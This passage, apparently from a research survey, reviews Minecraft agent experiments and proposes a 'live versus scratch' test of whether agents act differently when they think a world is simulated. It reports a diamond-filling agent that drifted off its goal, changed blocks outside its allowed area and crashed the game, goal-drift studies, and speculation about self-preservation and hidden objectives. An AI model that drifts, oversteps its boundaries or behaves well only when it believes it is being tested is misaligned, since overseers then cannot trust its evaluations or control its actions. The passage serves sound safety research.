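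What the policy can learn also depends on how accurately the world model copies the game. A person playing inside Dreamer 4's world model could complete 14 of 16 tasks, including building a wall and riding a boat. In the best earlier world model, the person could complete 5, and buildings that the player had never made tended to appear. In Dreamer 4's world model, inventory items still sometimes turn into other items, and the memory covers only 9.6 seconds. If an agent looked away from a cabin for longer than that, the cabin might be different or missing when the agent looked back, so an agent can't learn there that damage lasts.

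### Language models that write programs

Voyager, from 2023, controlled its agent with programs written by a language model. One part of the system proposed the next task, such as making a wooden pickaxe, and the language model wrote a Mineflayer program for it. The system stored working programs in a skill library so that later programs could call them, for example to chop wood. The language model itself did not change, so everything the agent learned was in the library. The agent's programs could also locate blocks hidden behind rock, up to 32 blocks away.

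Long-running agents of this kind mostly got as far as diamond tools, but in a 2026 experiment by Faldor and colleagues at Google DeepMind, four agents finished the game. Each controlled one character and ran on the company's Gemini 4 Argon model. The researchers gave them a paragraph telling them to defeat the Ender Dragon, along with general advice for any task, but no skill library or instructions on how to play. The agents divided up the work in the game's chat, wrote 2,783 programs, died 605 times and killed the dragon after 27 hours and 14 minutes.

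The agents built their own library as they went. Nineteen minutes in, one of them warned the others about a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting command, and all four later used a helper function that works around it, in 655 programs altogether. They also had to find the portal to the dragon's dimension, which was underground, 1.3 kilometres from their village and too far away for a block search. Players can find it by throwing an Eye of Ender, an item that flies towards it. One agent threw two from different places, recorded the directions and calculated where the lines crossed, which was 43 metres from the portal room.

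The dragon fight went slowly. It took nearly 14 hours, and for much of that time the team had not dealt with the crystals that kept restoring the dragon's health. The four characters each played for about 27 hours, a total of 109 player-hours, compared with a median of 45 hours for human players. But each character had a program running only about 40% of the time, while its agent spent the rest reading results, thinking and writing the next program. The run cost about $520 at introductory list prices.

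This was a single run on Easy difficulty, so it gives no success rate. Faldor and colleagues also point out that Mineflayer provided data about blocks behind solid rock and the dragon's internal state, and that the model had learned a lot about Minecraft in training. The run is good evidence that agents can write, repair and coordinate programs for more than a day, but much weaker evidence that they could find diamonds by looking for them or play using only what appears on a screen.

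### Between key presses and programs

A researcher doesn't have to choose between single key presses and whole programs. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *OpenHA*, compared several formats in between on a set of more than 800 Minecraft tasks. In each case a large model chooses an action in one of these formats, and a smaller policy can turn it into key presses:

| Format | What the large model writes | What remains for the smaller policy |
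|---|---|---|
| Language skill | "Chop down trees" | Finding a tree, reaching it and cutting it |
| Grounded action | Mine the oak log at point (100, 200) in the picture | Reaching the log and cutting it |
| Motion | "Go forward, turn left" | Choosing the exact keys |
| Latent action | One of 15,000 codes learned from recordings | Turning the code back into key presses |

No format was best everywhere. The best choice depended on the task, which is awkward for anyone who wants one agent to do everything. Wang and colleagues therefore had the large model write both levels itself, the abstract action A and then the key presses a:

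P(A, a | instruction, picture) = P(A | instruction, picture) × P(a | instruction, picture, A)

In a method called *Chain of Action*, an agent told to chop down a tree first writes that it will approach the tree at a certain point in the picture. That sentence becomes part of its input, so it next has to predict only how to get to that point. The agent no longer depends on a smaller policy that may not be capable enough, but it is slower because the large model has to write more before every key press. An agent trained on a mixture of formats did better overall than agents that specialised in one.

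Grounded actions are also useful for safety experiments. The agent has to point at something in its own picture, so it can't order a log destroyed if that log was never on its screen. If it points at a log in a cabin wall, the wall was in view, though the agent may not have recognised it as part of a building.

### What current tests measure

Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2023) built *MCU* to measure ability broadly. They criticized the task list in *MineDojo* for repeating itself, with two entries for building a Nether portal, and for including many creative tasks that were beyond even human players. Their own list has 3,452 small tasks in 11 categories, from mining to decorating a cave. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o writes the starting conditions for each task, and the system runs them in the game to check that they work. The same task can have easier and harder versions, such as hunting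 a sheep with a diamond sword or with a wooden one.

GPT-4o also does the grading. It writes criteria for the task, looks at frames from a video of the attempt, and scores six qualities, including how far the agent got, whether it did unnecessary things, and whether it noticed its own mistakes. Zheng and colleagues report 91.5% agreement with human ratings, at about an eighth of the cost. The agents they tested had made progress on completing tasks and using materials, but were poor at creativity and at recognising errors. This kind of grading can cover tasks that no simple function can check, but it can miss brief damage that occurs between two sampled frames.

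Ju and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks reward knowledge of Minecraft itself. A model that has read the recipe for a pickaxe can pass a test that an equally good explorer fails, so the result is weak evidence of how either would do in an unfamiliar place. They therefore discarded more than half of the MCU tasks they started from. They combined the rest into scenes with hidden intermediate steps, and human reviewers kept 813. The agent gets three minutes of game time and sees up to 20 recent frames. Fixed rules check its progress, for instance whether the right item is in its inventory.

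| Model | One step | Two to four steps | Four steps only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78% | 24% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 74% | 20% | 8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55% | 14% | 6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 40% | 8% | 3% |
| Llama 3.2 90B Vision | 27% | 2% | 0% |

The narrow lead at the top deserves some caution because Claude Opus 4.6 helped select the tasks and build the scenes, and the reviewers judged each scene by watching the same model attempt it. Scenes that suited this model may have been more likely to be kept. The drop in performance from one step to four is a more reliable result, because it occurs in every model.

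*EviCraft* keeps the game knowledge in, and even gives agents a written guide to the depths at which ores lie. It tests whether they can find what they need. Each run lasts one hour of game time, and the score, from 0 to 300, depends on the furthest milestone reached:

| Model | Line-of-sight rule | Full access |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 154 | 198 |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 140 | 177 |
| Qwen 3.8 Flash | 138 | 178 |
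| GLM 5.3 Flash | 136 | 169 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 122 | 158 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 46 | 56 |

The smallest model gained little from full access because it often could not use the ore even when led to it. Kimi K3.1 Pro got past the diamond but stalled at obsidian, the next hidden resource, which it reached in 12% of runs under the line-of-sight rule and 82% with full access. Extra time helped only a little. When Yi and colleagues gave DeepSeek's model two hours instead of one, its diamond rate rose from 32% to 46%, but it still almost never reached obsidian.

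Agents score higher on finding their way through buildings and streets, and those scores have risen quickly. GPT-6 Astra leads on the tours by Cao and colleagues with 85.6%. Claude Opus 5.5 completed 73.9%, and its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, completed 50.6% at its highest effort setting. The best model with openly available weights, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, completed 23.9%. These agents work from screenshots, and the game keeps running while they think.

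### What a low score can mean

An agent that fails to collect wood gets the same score whatever the cause. It may not have recognised the tree, it may have recognised it but done things in the wrong order, or its interface may not have provided something it needed, such as an image of where it was ten seconds ago.

Ju and colleagues tried to separate the causes of failure by listing the abilities that each milestone requires. Claude Opus 4.6 passed 62% of the requirements for perception, 60% for action and 55% for reasoning, and most other models also did worst on reasoning. They interpret this as evidence that models are better at perception than at reasoning. The method can't establish that firmly, because a failed milestone counts against every ability on its list, whichever one was missing. People who watched Claude Opus 4.6's failures most often attributed them to navigation, which can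 fail because of poor perception or poor planning.

Changing one thing and running the agent again is more informative. Under *EviCraft*'s line-of-sight rule, agents perceive more than any human player because they see in all directions and in the dark, and receive the exact name of every visible block. Poor recognition therefore can't explain why they fail to find diamonds. Yi and colleagues then ran DeepSeek's model on separate stages of the game. In stages where everything it needed was visible or supplied, it succeeded in 148 of 150 attempts under the line-of-sight rule and 149 of 150 with full access. In stages with a hidden target, it succeeded in 41 of 150 attempts under the line-of-sight rule and 125 of 150 with full access.

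Human operators with the same commands and line-of-sight information found diamonds in 22 of 30 attempts, while the model found them in 11 of 30. So the commands and information were good enough, and the model's way of searching was at fault. In another stage, the character had to fight blazes, fire-throwing monsters in the Nether. Full access raised the model's successes only from 2 to 7 out of 30, and its character died in the rest, so the main difficulty there was staying alive.

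Cao and colleagues ran a similar check by drawing the correct route on the ground as a green trail. This should have helped a lot if the agents had failed only because they could not work out a route, but the success rate of DeepSeek's model fell by 2.8 points and that of another open model, GLM-5.3-Flash, did not change. By contrast, displaying the character's position and a small local map raised their success rates by 6.1 and 4.0 points respectively. In a copy of the White House, DeepSeek's model recognised that a passage was blocked but did not change its plan, and spent 142.7 minutes going back through the same nearby rooms. GPT-6 Astra, which had entered by the same door, found a way round in 2.4 minutes.

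The interface can also lower a score without any change in the agent's abilities. When Ju and colleagues let Claude Opus 4.6 keep only one frame instead of 20, its overall success rate fell from 41% to 23%. Keeping 50 frames also lowered the rate, to 38%, perhaps because old frames distracted the model from the current one.

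## Safety experiments run in block worlds

Researchers have to define good conduct before they can measure an agent's conduct in a block world. They have tried using human judges, written rules and reward functions, and one company's plan relies on how much fun the other players have.

### Waterfalls, animal pens and human judges

BASALT began in 2021 as a contest for agents that learn from people instead of from a reward function. Shah, Wild and colleagues (2021), in *The MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*, set four tasks and described each in a paragraph of English:

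- find a cave
- make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it
- build a pen beside a village house and lead a pair of farm animals into it
- build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village

Minecraft has no camera, so the agent threw a snowball to signal that it was taking a picture. Entrants could train their agents however they liked, as long as they didn't extract extra data from the game. The organisers supplied recordings of people doing the tasks.

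Shah and colleagues wanted an open world because simpler games reveal what the designer wants. In many Atari games, the character dies when the agent plays badly, and earlier researchers had found that agents driven only by curiosity, with no reward, still got high scores. A method for learning from people could therefore do well on Atari without learning anything from them. In Minecraft, a character doesn't die for building an ugly house, so an agent can't learn to build an attractive one just by trying to survive.

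Of the four tasks, the house task is most like the neighbour's cabin example. No simple function could check whether the new house matches the old ones, so people judged the results.

A judge watched two videos, showing two agents in the same test world, and chose the agent that had done the task better. TrueSkill, a rating system that Microsoft developed for online games, turned these choices into a ranking. It keeps an estimate μ of each agent's skill and a number σ for how uncertain that estimate is. Leaving draws aside, the probability that agent A beats agent B is

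P(A beats B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² + 2β²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which rises from 0 to 1, and β allows for luck in a single match. After each match the winner's μ goes up, the loser's goes down, and both σs shrink. A surprising result moves the estimates further than an expected one. With TrueSkill's usual starting values, two new agents both have a μ of 25 and a σ of 8.3. After one match their μs are about 29 and 21, and σ has fallen to about 7.2. The organisers planned to choose the matches that would tell them most and to stop once the ranking was reasonably stable.

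The organizers rescaled the scores within each task to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averaged each entrant's four results so that no single task could decide the contest. The final score therefore ranks agents only against each other, and one would still have come first in the waterfall task if they had all failed to make a waterfall.

After the second contest, Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *BEDD*, published a dataset from the project. It has 26 million image-action pairs from 361 hours of human play, and 3,049 comparisons in which 65 paid workers judged 17 players. Two of the players were human experts, and most of the rest were entries from the 2022 contest. The main scores were:

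| Player | Normalised TrueSkill score |
|---|---|
| Second human expert | 2.43 |
| First human expert | 2.17 |
| GoUp, the best entry | 0.73 |
| UniTeam, the next best | 0.13 |
| Simple imitation of human play | −0.32 |
| Random actions | −1.35 |

These scores are for agents from 2022 and don't show what current agents can do. The judging method is less dated. The judges also answered narrower questions, and their answers showed that GoUp made waterfalls almost as reliably as people did but chose poor locations and took poor pictures, which a simple count of waterfalls would have missed.

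Some of the narrower questions concerned harm. Milani and colleagues suggest checking that the random agent scores badly on everything except causing the least harm. Such an agent builds nothing, but it also usually does little damage to the village because it isn't capable of much.

Human judges have weaknesses too. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that judges may overlook things that matter or give too much weight to things that don't. For example, judges might not penalize an agent whose waterfall floods a house after the camera has turned away. Shah and colleagues also expected entrants to aim for whatever the judges would prefer.

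### A box full of diamond

In *Detecting AI Agent Failure Modes in Simulations*, Michael Andrzejewski describes a hackathon project with Melwina Albuquerque that used a much simpler standard, a boundary on the map. They told a language model to fill an area of 100 by 100 by 320 blocks with diamond and leave everything outside it alone.

The agent typed server commands that change the world directly, so it did not have to mine or carry anything. Its main command, `/fill`, fills a box-shaped region with a single material, changing at most 32,768 blocks at a time. The coordinates in the prompt enclose about 3.27 million blocks if the edges count, so the job takes at least 100 commands. After each set of commands, the program sent "Continue". The model could always see its instructions, but only its last ten actions.

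In early runs the agent also tried commands that hand out items, create creatures and copy structures. It made chests full of diamonds, changed things outside the area and crashed the game. The team rewrote the prompt to steer the agent towards `/fill`, and the crashes stopped.

The agent then showed a different problem. It placed only diamond blocks for the first five to ten actions, but at action 14 it placed diamond ore (rock containing diamonds), and at action 22 it filled a region with gold ore. Over the next 20 actions it used materials such as gold, glass and end stone (a pale rock), and seemed to be building a castle. The first wrong block came at roughly the same action in several trials.

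The diamond ore may not have been a mistake. The final prompt includes the name "Diamond Maximizer" for the agent, an instruction to be creative and a request for as many diamonds as possible. It doesn't specify that only diamond blocks count, so diamond ore could defensibly count too, but gold ore could not.

Andrzejewski suggests that the model occasionally picks an unlikely word, such as "diamond_ore" for "diamond_block", and that the slip then stays among its recent actions and makes similar slips more likely. The lasting effect is plausible, but occasional random slips don't fit the timing well. If each action had a 1 in 14 chance of being a slip, the first slip would fall between actions 12 and 16 in only about one run in seven, and would rarely do so in several runs in a row. It seems more likely that something changes at about that stage. The cause may be the ten-action memory limit,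 since the agent first loses sight of an earlier action when it chooses its twelfth. Andrzejewski reports no runs with a longer memory, so this is only a guess.

To fix this, the team added a second model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, which looked at the agent's recent actions from time to time, with no memory of its earlier checks, and restated the goal if the agent had strayed. The agent completed the task in 0 of 5 initial runs and in 5 of 5 runs with the checker. If the checker had made no difference, all five successes would fall in the runs that used it well under 1% of the time.

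But the prompt had also changed, and Andrzejewski doesn't say which version the five failed runs used. He saw drift after the rewrite, so the new prompt was not enough by itself, but it's unclear from the figures how much of the improvement came from the checker. To find out, the team would have needed to test the new prompt without the checker and the old prompt with it. They could also have tested a program that restated the goal every ten actions without checking anything, because the reminders alone may have caused the improvement.

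He writes that the checker eliminated goal drift completely, but later says it had trouble detecting subtle drift. At first, neither model detected that some commands selected targets across the whole world and so affected creatures or objects outside the area. Human players could not have replaced the checker, because the agent had usually moved on before they could react.

### Goal drift outside Minecraft

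Andrzejewski called the failure *goal drift* and thought it was new. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define it as an agent's tendency to move away from its original objective over time. They knew of no earlier study of how it affects agents on long tasks, so he may well have been early to identify it. But other researchers had already shown that language models change their behaviour after seeing many examples of something in their input, so much of his explanation was already known. Goal drift also occurs outside Minecraft.

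Arike and colleagues put agents in charge of an investment fund in a simulated stock market. An agent might have the goal of keeping the fund's carbon emissions low while emails and news articles pressed it to make more money. The main score compares runs with and without this pressure:

GD = φ_baseline − φ_test

Here φ is the share of the available budget that the agent invests in line with its goal. If it invests 80% that way when left alone and 60% under pressure, GD is 0.2. A negative result counts as 0.

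All four models, which date from 2024, drifted to some degree. When the prompt simply stated a profit goal, scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. A stronger prompt, which called profit the agent's only goal and told it to ignore emissions completely, reduced drift in every model. The rewritten prompt is therefore a serious alternative explanation for part of the improvement in the diamond experiment.

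The researchers also looked for the cause. They told agents to follow a temporary goal first, such as making money, and then return to the original one. Drift grew with the length of the temporary phase. This could have happened because the original instructions were now further back in the text, or because the agent was copying its own recent behaviour, so the researchers tested each explanation separately:

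- They replaced the temporary phase with meaningless text of the same length. Drift was mostly much lower than before, so distance from the instructions explains little of it.
- They kept the messages sent to the agent but replaced its replies with nonsense. The more nonsense replies there were, the more the agent drifted, as it would if it were copying them.

Most of the correlations behind the second result were not statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call it only suggestive. The result does fit the diamond agent, which always saw its goal followed by at most ten short actions. Distance from the goal is very unlikely to have been the problem there, but ten commands that keep mentioning ore and glass are enough to form a pattern.

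Newer models are less likely to drift from their goal under pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), Menon, Saebo and colleagues ran the stock-market simulation with models released up to late 2025. Under pressure alone, only the old GPT-4o mini drifted noticeably. They then let GPT-4o mini drift for 30 steps and had other models continue from its record. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued in the wrong direction, while GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the original goal.

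The setting also mattered. In a simulated emergency room, where agents had to put insured patients first, most models recovered fully after such a handover. Menon and colleagues think this may be because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a portfolio, but they didn't test that explanation. Their results suggest that a recent model given the diamond task might never start building a castle itself, but might still continue one that a weaker agent had left half-built.

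Adding a checker can cause a similar problem. *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes goal drift in groups of agents, where one agent puts its own role ahead of the shared task. A checker whose role is to approve only work that is beyond doubt may reject results that already meet the goal. In the diamond task, such a checker could keep interrupting an agent that was doing everything right. If the agent eventually finished, a count of completed areas would not show these interruptions.

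### Training an agent to stay alive

A small research team tried to teach an agent to survive by using a reward function instead of instructions in words. It took the VPT agent that OpenAI had trained to make diamond pickaxes and trained it further to explore without dying, using these rewards:

| Event | Reward |
|---|---|
| One step alive | 0.0002 |
| A new patch of ground, 4 by 4 blocks | 2 |
| Damage | −2 per point |
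| A new type of landscape, such as desert | 100 |
| Death | −300 |

The reward mostly encourages exploration and penalizes dying, and it gives few points for staying alive. A character earns 4.8 points for surviving a full twenty-minute day, less than it gets for three new patches of ground. If it rushes recklessly through four new landscapes and then dies, it still comes out 100 points ahead.

At first, the agent got little practice at night, because characters die more often after dark and each death restarted the game, normally in daytime. The team corrected this by starting 70% of episodes at night. They report that the agent learned to avoid monsters, drowning and falls, and to behave differently after dark. They did not evaluate the agent thoroughly, so this is only a promising observation.

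In a second experiment, the team rewarded only item collection to see whether the agent would learn to survive anyway, since a dead character collects nothing. Some AI safety researchers expect capable agents to protect themselves for similar reasons, whatever their goals. This agent gathered items well but never learned to eat or build a shelter, and it kept dying of hunger or at night. The result is only weak evidence against the researchers' expectation, because the agent had not learned these skills in its earlier training and was unlikely to discover them by trial and error.

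In the third experiment, the team tried to teach the agent to make an iron sword in five stages. The agent either kept to its old habits or wandered at random. The team saw signs of a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained network that pursues an objective of its own, in this case one left over from earlier training.

Too little training is a simpler explanation for the agent's failure to learn than a hidden goal. Each stage lasted 10,000 game ticks in ten parallel copies of the game, or at most about 83 minutes of play in total, whereas VPT's original trial-and-error training took more than 20 years of game time. The agent may also have learned the wrong behavior from the penalties. It lost 0.1 points per tick and 50 points for dying, so it lost as many points in 25 seconds without progress as it did by dying. Dying early could have been the better choice, depending on how heavily the training discounted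 later penalties.

### Looking inside the wood-cutter

Researchers could avoid some of this guesswork if they could read an agent's aims from its network. EleutherAI tried this with the wood-cutting agent it had trained in Minetester. The agent's network is small. The system shrinks the picture and turns it grey, three layers process it, and then one output chooses the action while the other estimates future reward.

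Without using the game, the team first generated artificial pictures that made the network as likely as possible to turn left or right, then looked for patterns in them. The pictures were murky, but from them the team hypothesized that trees look rough and the agent turns towards whichever side looks rougher.

The team then gave the network screenshots with a tree on one side. The network's output favoured turning towards the tree, and mirroring the picture reversed the direction. This held for several kinds of tree and against different backgrounds. It also held at night, when trees look brighter than their surroundings instead of darker, so the agent was not simply turning towards the darker side.

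Finally, the team investigated how the network did this. The first layer contained detectors for edges, light and darkness. In the second, many units responded to brightness, and one responded fairly consistently to trees, but the team could not identify what a large group responded to. The third layer also had a tree detector, and the team calculated that its activity pushed the agent to turn in the expected direction.

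Further inspection of the network revealed less and less, and the team never fully understood it. They had found parts that help the agent turn towards trees, but had no full account of how the rest contributes. The trained agent also sometimes left the bottom log of a tree in place and climbed on it to reach the higher logs. The team's inspection doesn't explain how it came to do that.

Poor tools also slowed the work. The team had to reconstruct by hand what the network received from each screenshot and had no good way to record what a player did.

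EleutherAI concluded that even this simple policy is hard to interpret without knowing the game and the training objective. That is a problem for safety researchers, who most want to interpret agents whose objectives are uncertain. In the cabin example, researchers could show the network a picture of a log wall and see whether the tree detector responds. A response would suggest that the agent might head for the cabin. But the reward did not depend on who owned the logs, so even a complete interpretation of the network would probably find no respect for property.

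### Whether an agent spares the tree house

None of these experiments reproduces the case in which a helper, asked for wood, chopped down a player's tree house. The diamond agent had an explicit boundary, which a short program could have enforced by rejecting any command with coordinates outside the area. Obeying such a rule is part of the task, like avoiding the ghosts in Pac-Man. The helper had no rule about tree houses, and a person playing for the first time would hardly have needed one.

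One proposed experiment would test for this kind of understanding:

1. Take a model that has had some general safety training, such as learning from people's ratings of its answers, with no examples from Minecraft.
2. Train it to play well using only objective goals, for example filling a chest with gold, killing the dragon or gathering 100 villagers in one place.
3. Let it play with people, ask it for things like wood, and watch whether it spares what they care about and whether the game stays fun.

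The second step rules out feedback on whether a waterfall is pretty or whether the other players are enjoying themselves. An agent trained on that feedback would learn what people value in Minecraft. If it then spared the tree house, it might only be applying that training, and the experiment is meant to test whether good conduct extends to a situation that the safety training did not cover.

Under the proposal, people also state beforehand how the result would affect their views. Someone who trusts a particular safety method says whether a ruined server would reduce that trust, and a sceptic says whether a spared tree house would increase theirs. If neither would change their mind, there is little point in running the experiment.

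This is nearly the opposite of BASALT's approach, in which the agent learns the task from human feedback. One reply in defense of BASALT was that people have to tell an agent what they want somehow, and that agents were not yet good enough to understand this without some training specific to Minecraft. That argument is now much weaker, because the agents that killed the dragon in Faldor and colleagues' work ran on a general-purpose model.

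A more serious objection is that language models have probably read many accounts of considerate and inconsiderate play, including complaints about wrecked houses, so Minecraft may not be out of distribution for them. The proposer raised this objection himself and wished for a series of games, each less familiar than the last, in which people would still have clear moral intuitions.

The experiment would still be informative if the agent failed. An agent that wrecks tree houses in a game it has read so much about will probably do worse somewhere unfamiliar. A success would say less, because the agent might have been repeating what it had read. (The result would also depend on whether the agent treats a wrecked house as part of the fun.)

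Another reply was that the interface causes some of these errors. A command to mine wood can send the character to a tree house that the language model has never seen. An agent with a human player's view and controls would probably make this mistake less often. As with the cabin behind the hill, researchers would have to make sure that the agent could see the house, for instance by using *EviCraft*'s line-of-sight rule. If the damage disappears under that rule, the command caused it and the safety training remains untested.

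### A game in which people's fun is the test

Encultured AI, a company that helped fund BASALT and its dataset, wanted to run a test like this at a much larger scale and planned to build its own video game. The company argued in its announcement that a world where many people have fun in many different ways would be a good place to try out new AI systems. An AI that spoiled the game for everyone probably shouldn't act on its own in the real world either. The company hoped eventually to challenge leading AI developers to make their systems play in a way that people would end up endorsing.

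If fun is the standard, nobody has to list everything an agent must leave alone. Players would object to a demolished tree house, and they might object to an agent that made the community unpleasant without breaking anything. The company mentioned both kinds of harm. It also expected its commercial interests to help, since a game that more people enjoy would bring in more income and more testers.

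However, players' enjoyment is only a loose measure of an agent's conduct. Most players could enjoy an agent that keeps tormenting one of them, and average enjoyment would still be high. An agent could also be dull but safe. The company's argument depends only on cases where an AI ruins the game, and the company did not claim that a popular AI would be safe to release.

One reader asked why Encultured AI didn't put an AI into Minecraft or Terraria, a similar two-dimensional building game. Both already have many players, while a new game can fail for reasons unrelated to AI. Another reader of the company's plan expected a sufficiently capable AI to work out that it was in a game and being tested. Its behavior there would then be poor evidence of how it would behave elsewhere. Nobody could keep the test secret from the AI for long, because members of the public would be talking to it freely.

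Encultured AI has since moved into health care. Its co-founder, Andrew Critch, now runs it as HealthcareAgents, according to Foresight Institute's *Andrew Critch*. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech*, Critch writes that he chose the field to preserve industries that specifically care for people, so that powerful businesses still have a commercial interest in keeping humans alive and well as machines take over more of the economy.

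## Parallel worlds with no causal contact

One reader of Encultured AI's plan expected a capable AI to recognise a game as a test. If it does, its good behaviour in the game is weak evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Researchers can't check for this by watching a single game world, because they have nothing to compare the agent's behaviour with. They could run two worlds, one standing for reality and one for a simulation, and see whether the same agent behaves differently in them.

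We call the first world *live* and the second *scratch*, the programmer's word for a space whose contents nobody needs to keep. Both are games, so the live world is only a stand-in for reality. The comparison can still show whether the agent distinguishes worlds that matter from worlds that don't, and how it acts on that distinction.

The design requires *causal separation*, which means that nothing done in one world can change the other. If the agent cuts up the neighbour's cabin in scratch, the cabin in live must stay standing. Otherwise an agent that cared only about the live world would have a reason to be careful in both, and researchers would learn nothing from seeing it behave the same way in each. Researchers can still make the worlds look alike by starting both from the same world seed.

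An agent might be able to tell the two worlds apart and treat them the same. It might treat them differently only because somebody told it which was which. Or it might know exactly which world is live and still want something that scratch supplies just as well. Each possibility needs its own test:

| Test | Question | What differs between the worlds | What the researchers record |
|---|---|---|---|
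| Twin test | Can the agent tell the worlds apart? | Details that nobody points out | How often a guesser can name the world from the agent's history |
| Label test | Does it act on the difference? | Only the label | How often the agent does harm under each label |
| Imitation test | Which world do its goals refer to? | Whether the result counts, and how much work it takes | Which world the agent works in |

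### Unlabelled twins

For the twin test, researchers could use the real game as the live world and a copy generated by a world model as scratch. The copy made by Dreamer 4, for instance, sometimes turns one inventory item into another. Or they could run both worlds on the same engine and change one small rule, such as how often it rains. The test then has four steps:

1. Freeze the agent, so that every run starts with the same policy, the same instructions and an empty memory.
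2. Toss a coin before each run to choose the world, and don't tell the agent the result.
3. Save the agent's full history.
4. Give the saved histories to several guessers, such as the agent itself, a trained classifier and some people, and ask them to name the world each history came from.

A guesser who learns nothing from the histories will be right half the time. If a guesser is reliably right more often than that, what the agent sees and does differs between the worlds.

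### How far conduct can differ

The guessers' success also limits how differently the agent can behave in the two worlds. Any act that the history records, such as striking the cabin wall, appears in some histories and not in others. Let E be the set of histories that contain it. The probability of the act in the live world is then P_live(E), and in scratch it is P_scratch(E). The *total variation distance* D is the largest gap that any set of histories can produce:

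D = max over all E of |P_live(E) − P_scratch(E)|

The gap for the cabin can't be larger than the largest gap there is, so it is at most D.

So far this follows from the definition alone. It becomes useful because D is tied to how well somebody could guess. Suppose a guesser answers "live" for every history in some set G and "scratch" for all others. The coin makes the two worlds equally likely, so the guesser is right with probability

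½ P_live(G) + ½ (1 − P_scratch(G)) = ½ + ½ (P_live(G) − P_scratch(G))

The best possible guesser picks the G that maximizes the last bracket. That maximum is D, so the guesser is right with probability ½ + D/2. If that probability is 60%, D is 0.2, and the probability of any recorded act differs by at most 20 percentage points between the two worlds.

For example, suppose it rains at the start of 60% of live runs and 40% of scratch runs, and the worlds are otherwise the same. The best guesser answers "live" when it rains and "scratch" when it doesn't, and is right 60% of the time. Now suppose an agent always destroys the cabin in dry weather and never does in the rain. It destroys the cabin in 40% of live runs and 60% of scratch runs, a gap of 20 points, which is the most the limit allows. But this agent is responding only to the rain and has no view about simulations. A gap between unlabelled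 twins shows that something in the worlds affected the agent, but researchers have to find out separately whether the agent took one of them to be simulated.

A guesser who sees the cabin in ruins is partly judging from the conduct itself. Researchers can avoid this by cutting each history off just before the act. Let P_live(h) and P_scratch(h) be the probabilities that the agent has the history h at that moment, and π(a | h) the probability that it then strikes. The gap in how often it strikes is

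Σ_h [P_live(h) − P_scratch(h)] π(a | h)

The policy is the same in both worlds, and π(a | h) always lies between 0 and 1. The sum is largest when the agent always strikes after histories that are more likely in live and never strikes after the others, and it then equals the D of the shortened histories. If the two worlds produce the same observations with the same probabilities up to the cabin door, the agent must strike equally often in both, however capable it is.

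The limit holds only if the world affects the agent's choices through the agent's history alone. A ready-made mining command that reads hidden blocks breaks this condition, so the agent's interface has to be what Yi and colleagues call "evidence-closed".

D also depends on the agent, so a value measured with a passive agent can't be reused for one that explores more. If the worlds differ only underground, D is 0 for an agent that never digs, but an agent that digs a shaft on the first morning may find the difference at once.

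Guessing also gets easier with time. Suppose each day's weather is drawn independently, with the same 60% and 40% chances of rain. After 25 Minecraft days, which take a little over eight hours, a guesser who answers "live" if most days were wet will be right about 85% of the time, and D will have risen from 0.2 to 0.69. An agent that has to behave the same for one short episode may therefore be free to behave very differently by the end of a long one.

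### Measuring the distance from both sides

Researchers can measure how often a particular guesser is right, but they can't know that no better guesser exists, so the agent's own answers are weak evidence that two worlds are indistinguishable. If a guesser is right with probability p, the distance D is at least 2p − 1. For example, if the agent names the right world 52% of the time, D is at least 0.04, but a classifier trained on the same kind of histories may reach 60%, which raises the minimum to 0.2. The agent may have missed the clue or detected it without reporting it.

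Asking an agent "Is this world real?" halfway through a run may also change how it behaves afterwards, because the question becomes part of its history. It is safer to ask a copy of the agent once the run is over. Too few runs also make the figures imprecise. If a classifier correctly identifies 120 out of 200 new histories, the 95% interval for its accuracy is about 53% to 67%, so the lower bound it gives for D could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.34.

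To show that the distance is small, researchers need an upper limit on it, which matched pairs of runs can provide. Ness, Cannizzaro and colleagues (2026), in *Multiverse Mechanica*, built a fantasy battle game that produces such pairs. In one scene, an archer attacks a warrior who may have a shield. Warriors with heavy weapons can't carry one, so comparing shielded with unshielded warriors in ordinary play also means comparing warriors with different weapons. Forcing a shield on some warriors and not on others solves this problem, but only on average, because individual fights still vary.

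Ness and colleagues run the same turn twice with the same starting state, player input and random seed, changing only the shield. Anything the shield can't affect, such as the warrior's weapon, stays identical, while the things it can affect, such as whether the warrior blocks the attack and takes damage, can change. The researchers built the game to help models that generate game video learn a game's rules as well as its look. It doesn't test agents, but it produces the kind of paired runs that a twin test needs.

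Suppose researchers run the agent once in live and once in scratch, with the same seed and the same random numbers behind the agent's choices. Two identical histories contain the same acts, so only pairs of runs that differ can add to a gap in conduct. D therefore can't be larger than the probability that a pair differs. If 200 pairs all match, the 95% upper limit on that probability is about 1.5%, so at that confidence level no recorded act is more than about 1.5 percentage points more likely in one world than in the other.

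This upper limit is often far too high. If leaves fall in a different random pattern in each run, every pair will differ even though the leaves don't help anyone guess. Researchers may also be unable to fix the agent's random numbers when it runs on a company's servers. They would then have to report a range that starts at the best guesser's result and may have no useful upper limit.

### The same world under two labels

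In the label test, the researchers make two copies of one world and describe them differently in the agent's instructions. An agent sent for wood might read "This is the live world, where other people's buildings are permanent" in one copy and "This is a scratch world, which we delete after this run" in the other. The map, the task and the rest of the instructions stay the same. The researchers flip a coin to choose the label for each run, and whoever counts the damage doesn't see which label the agent got.

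The label removes the limit from the twin test. Every history now contains one sentence or the other, so anyone can identify the labelled world with certainty. D is therefore 1, and the agent's conduct can differ by up to 100 points. The label caused any gap beyond chance, because nothing else differed.

Suppose an agent does 200 runs labelled "live" and 200 labelled "scratch", and the researchers count a run as harmful if the agent damages the cabin at all.

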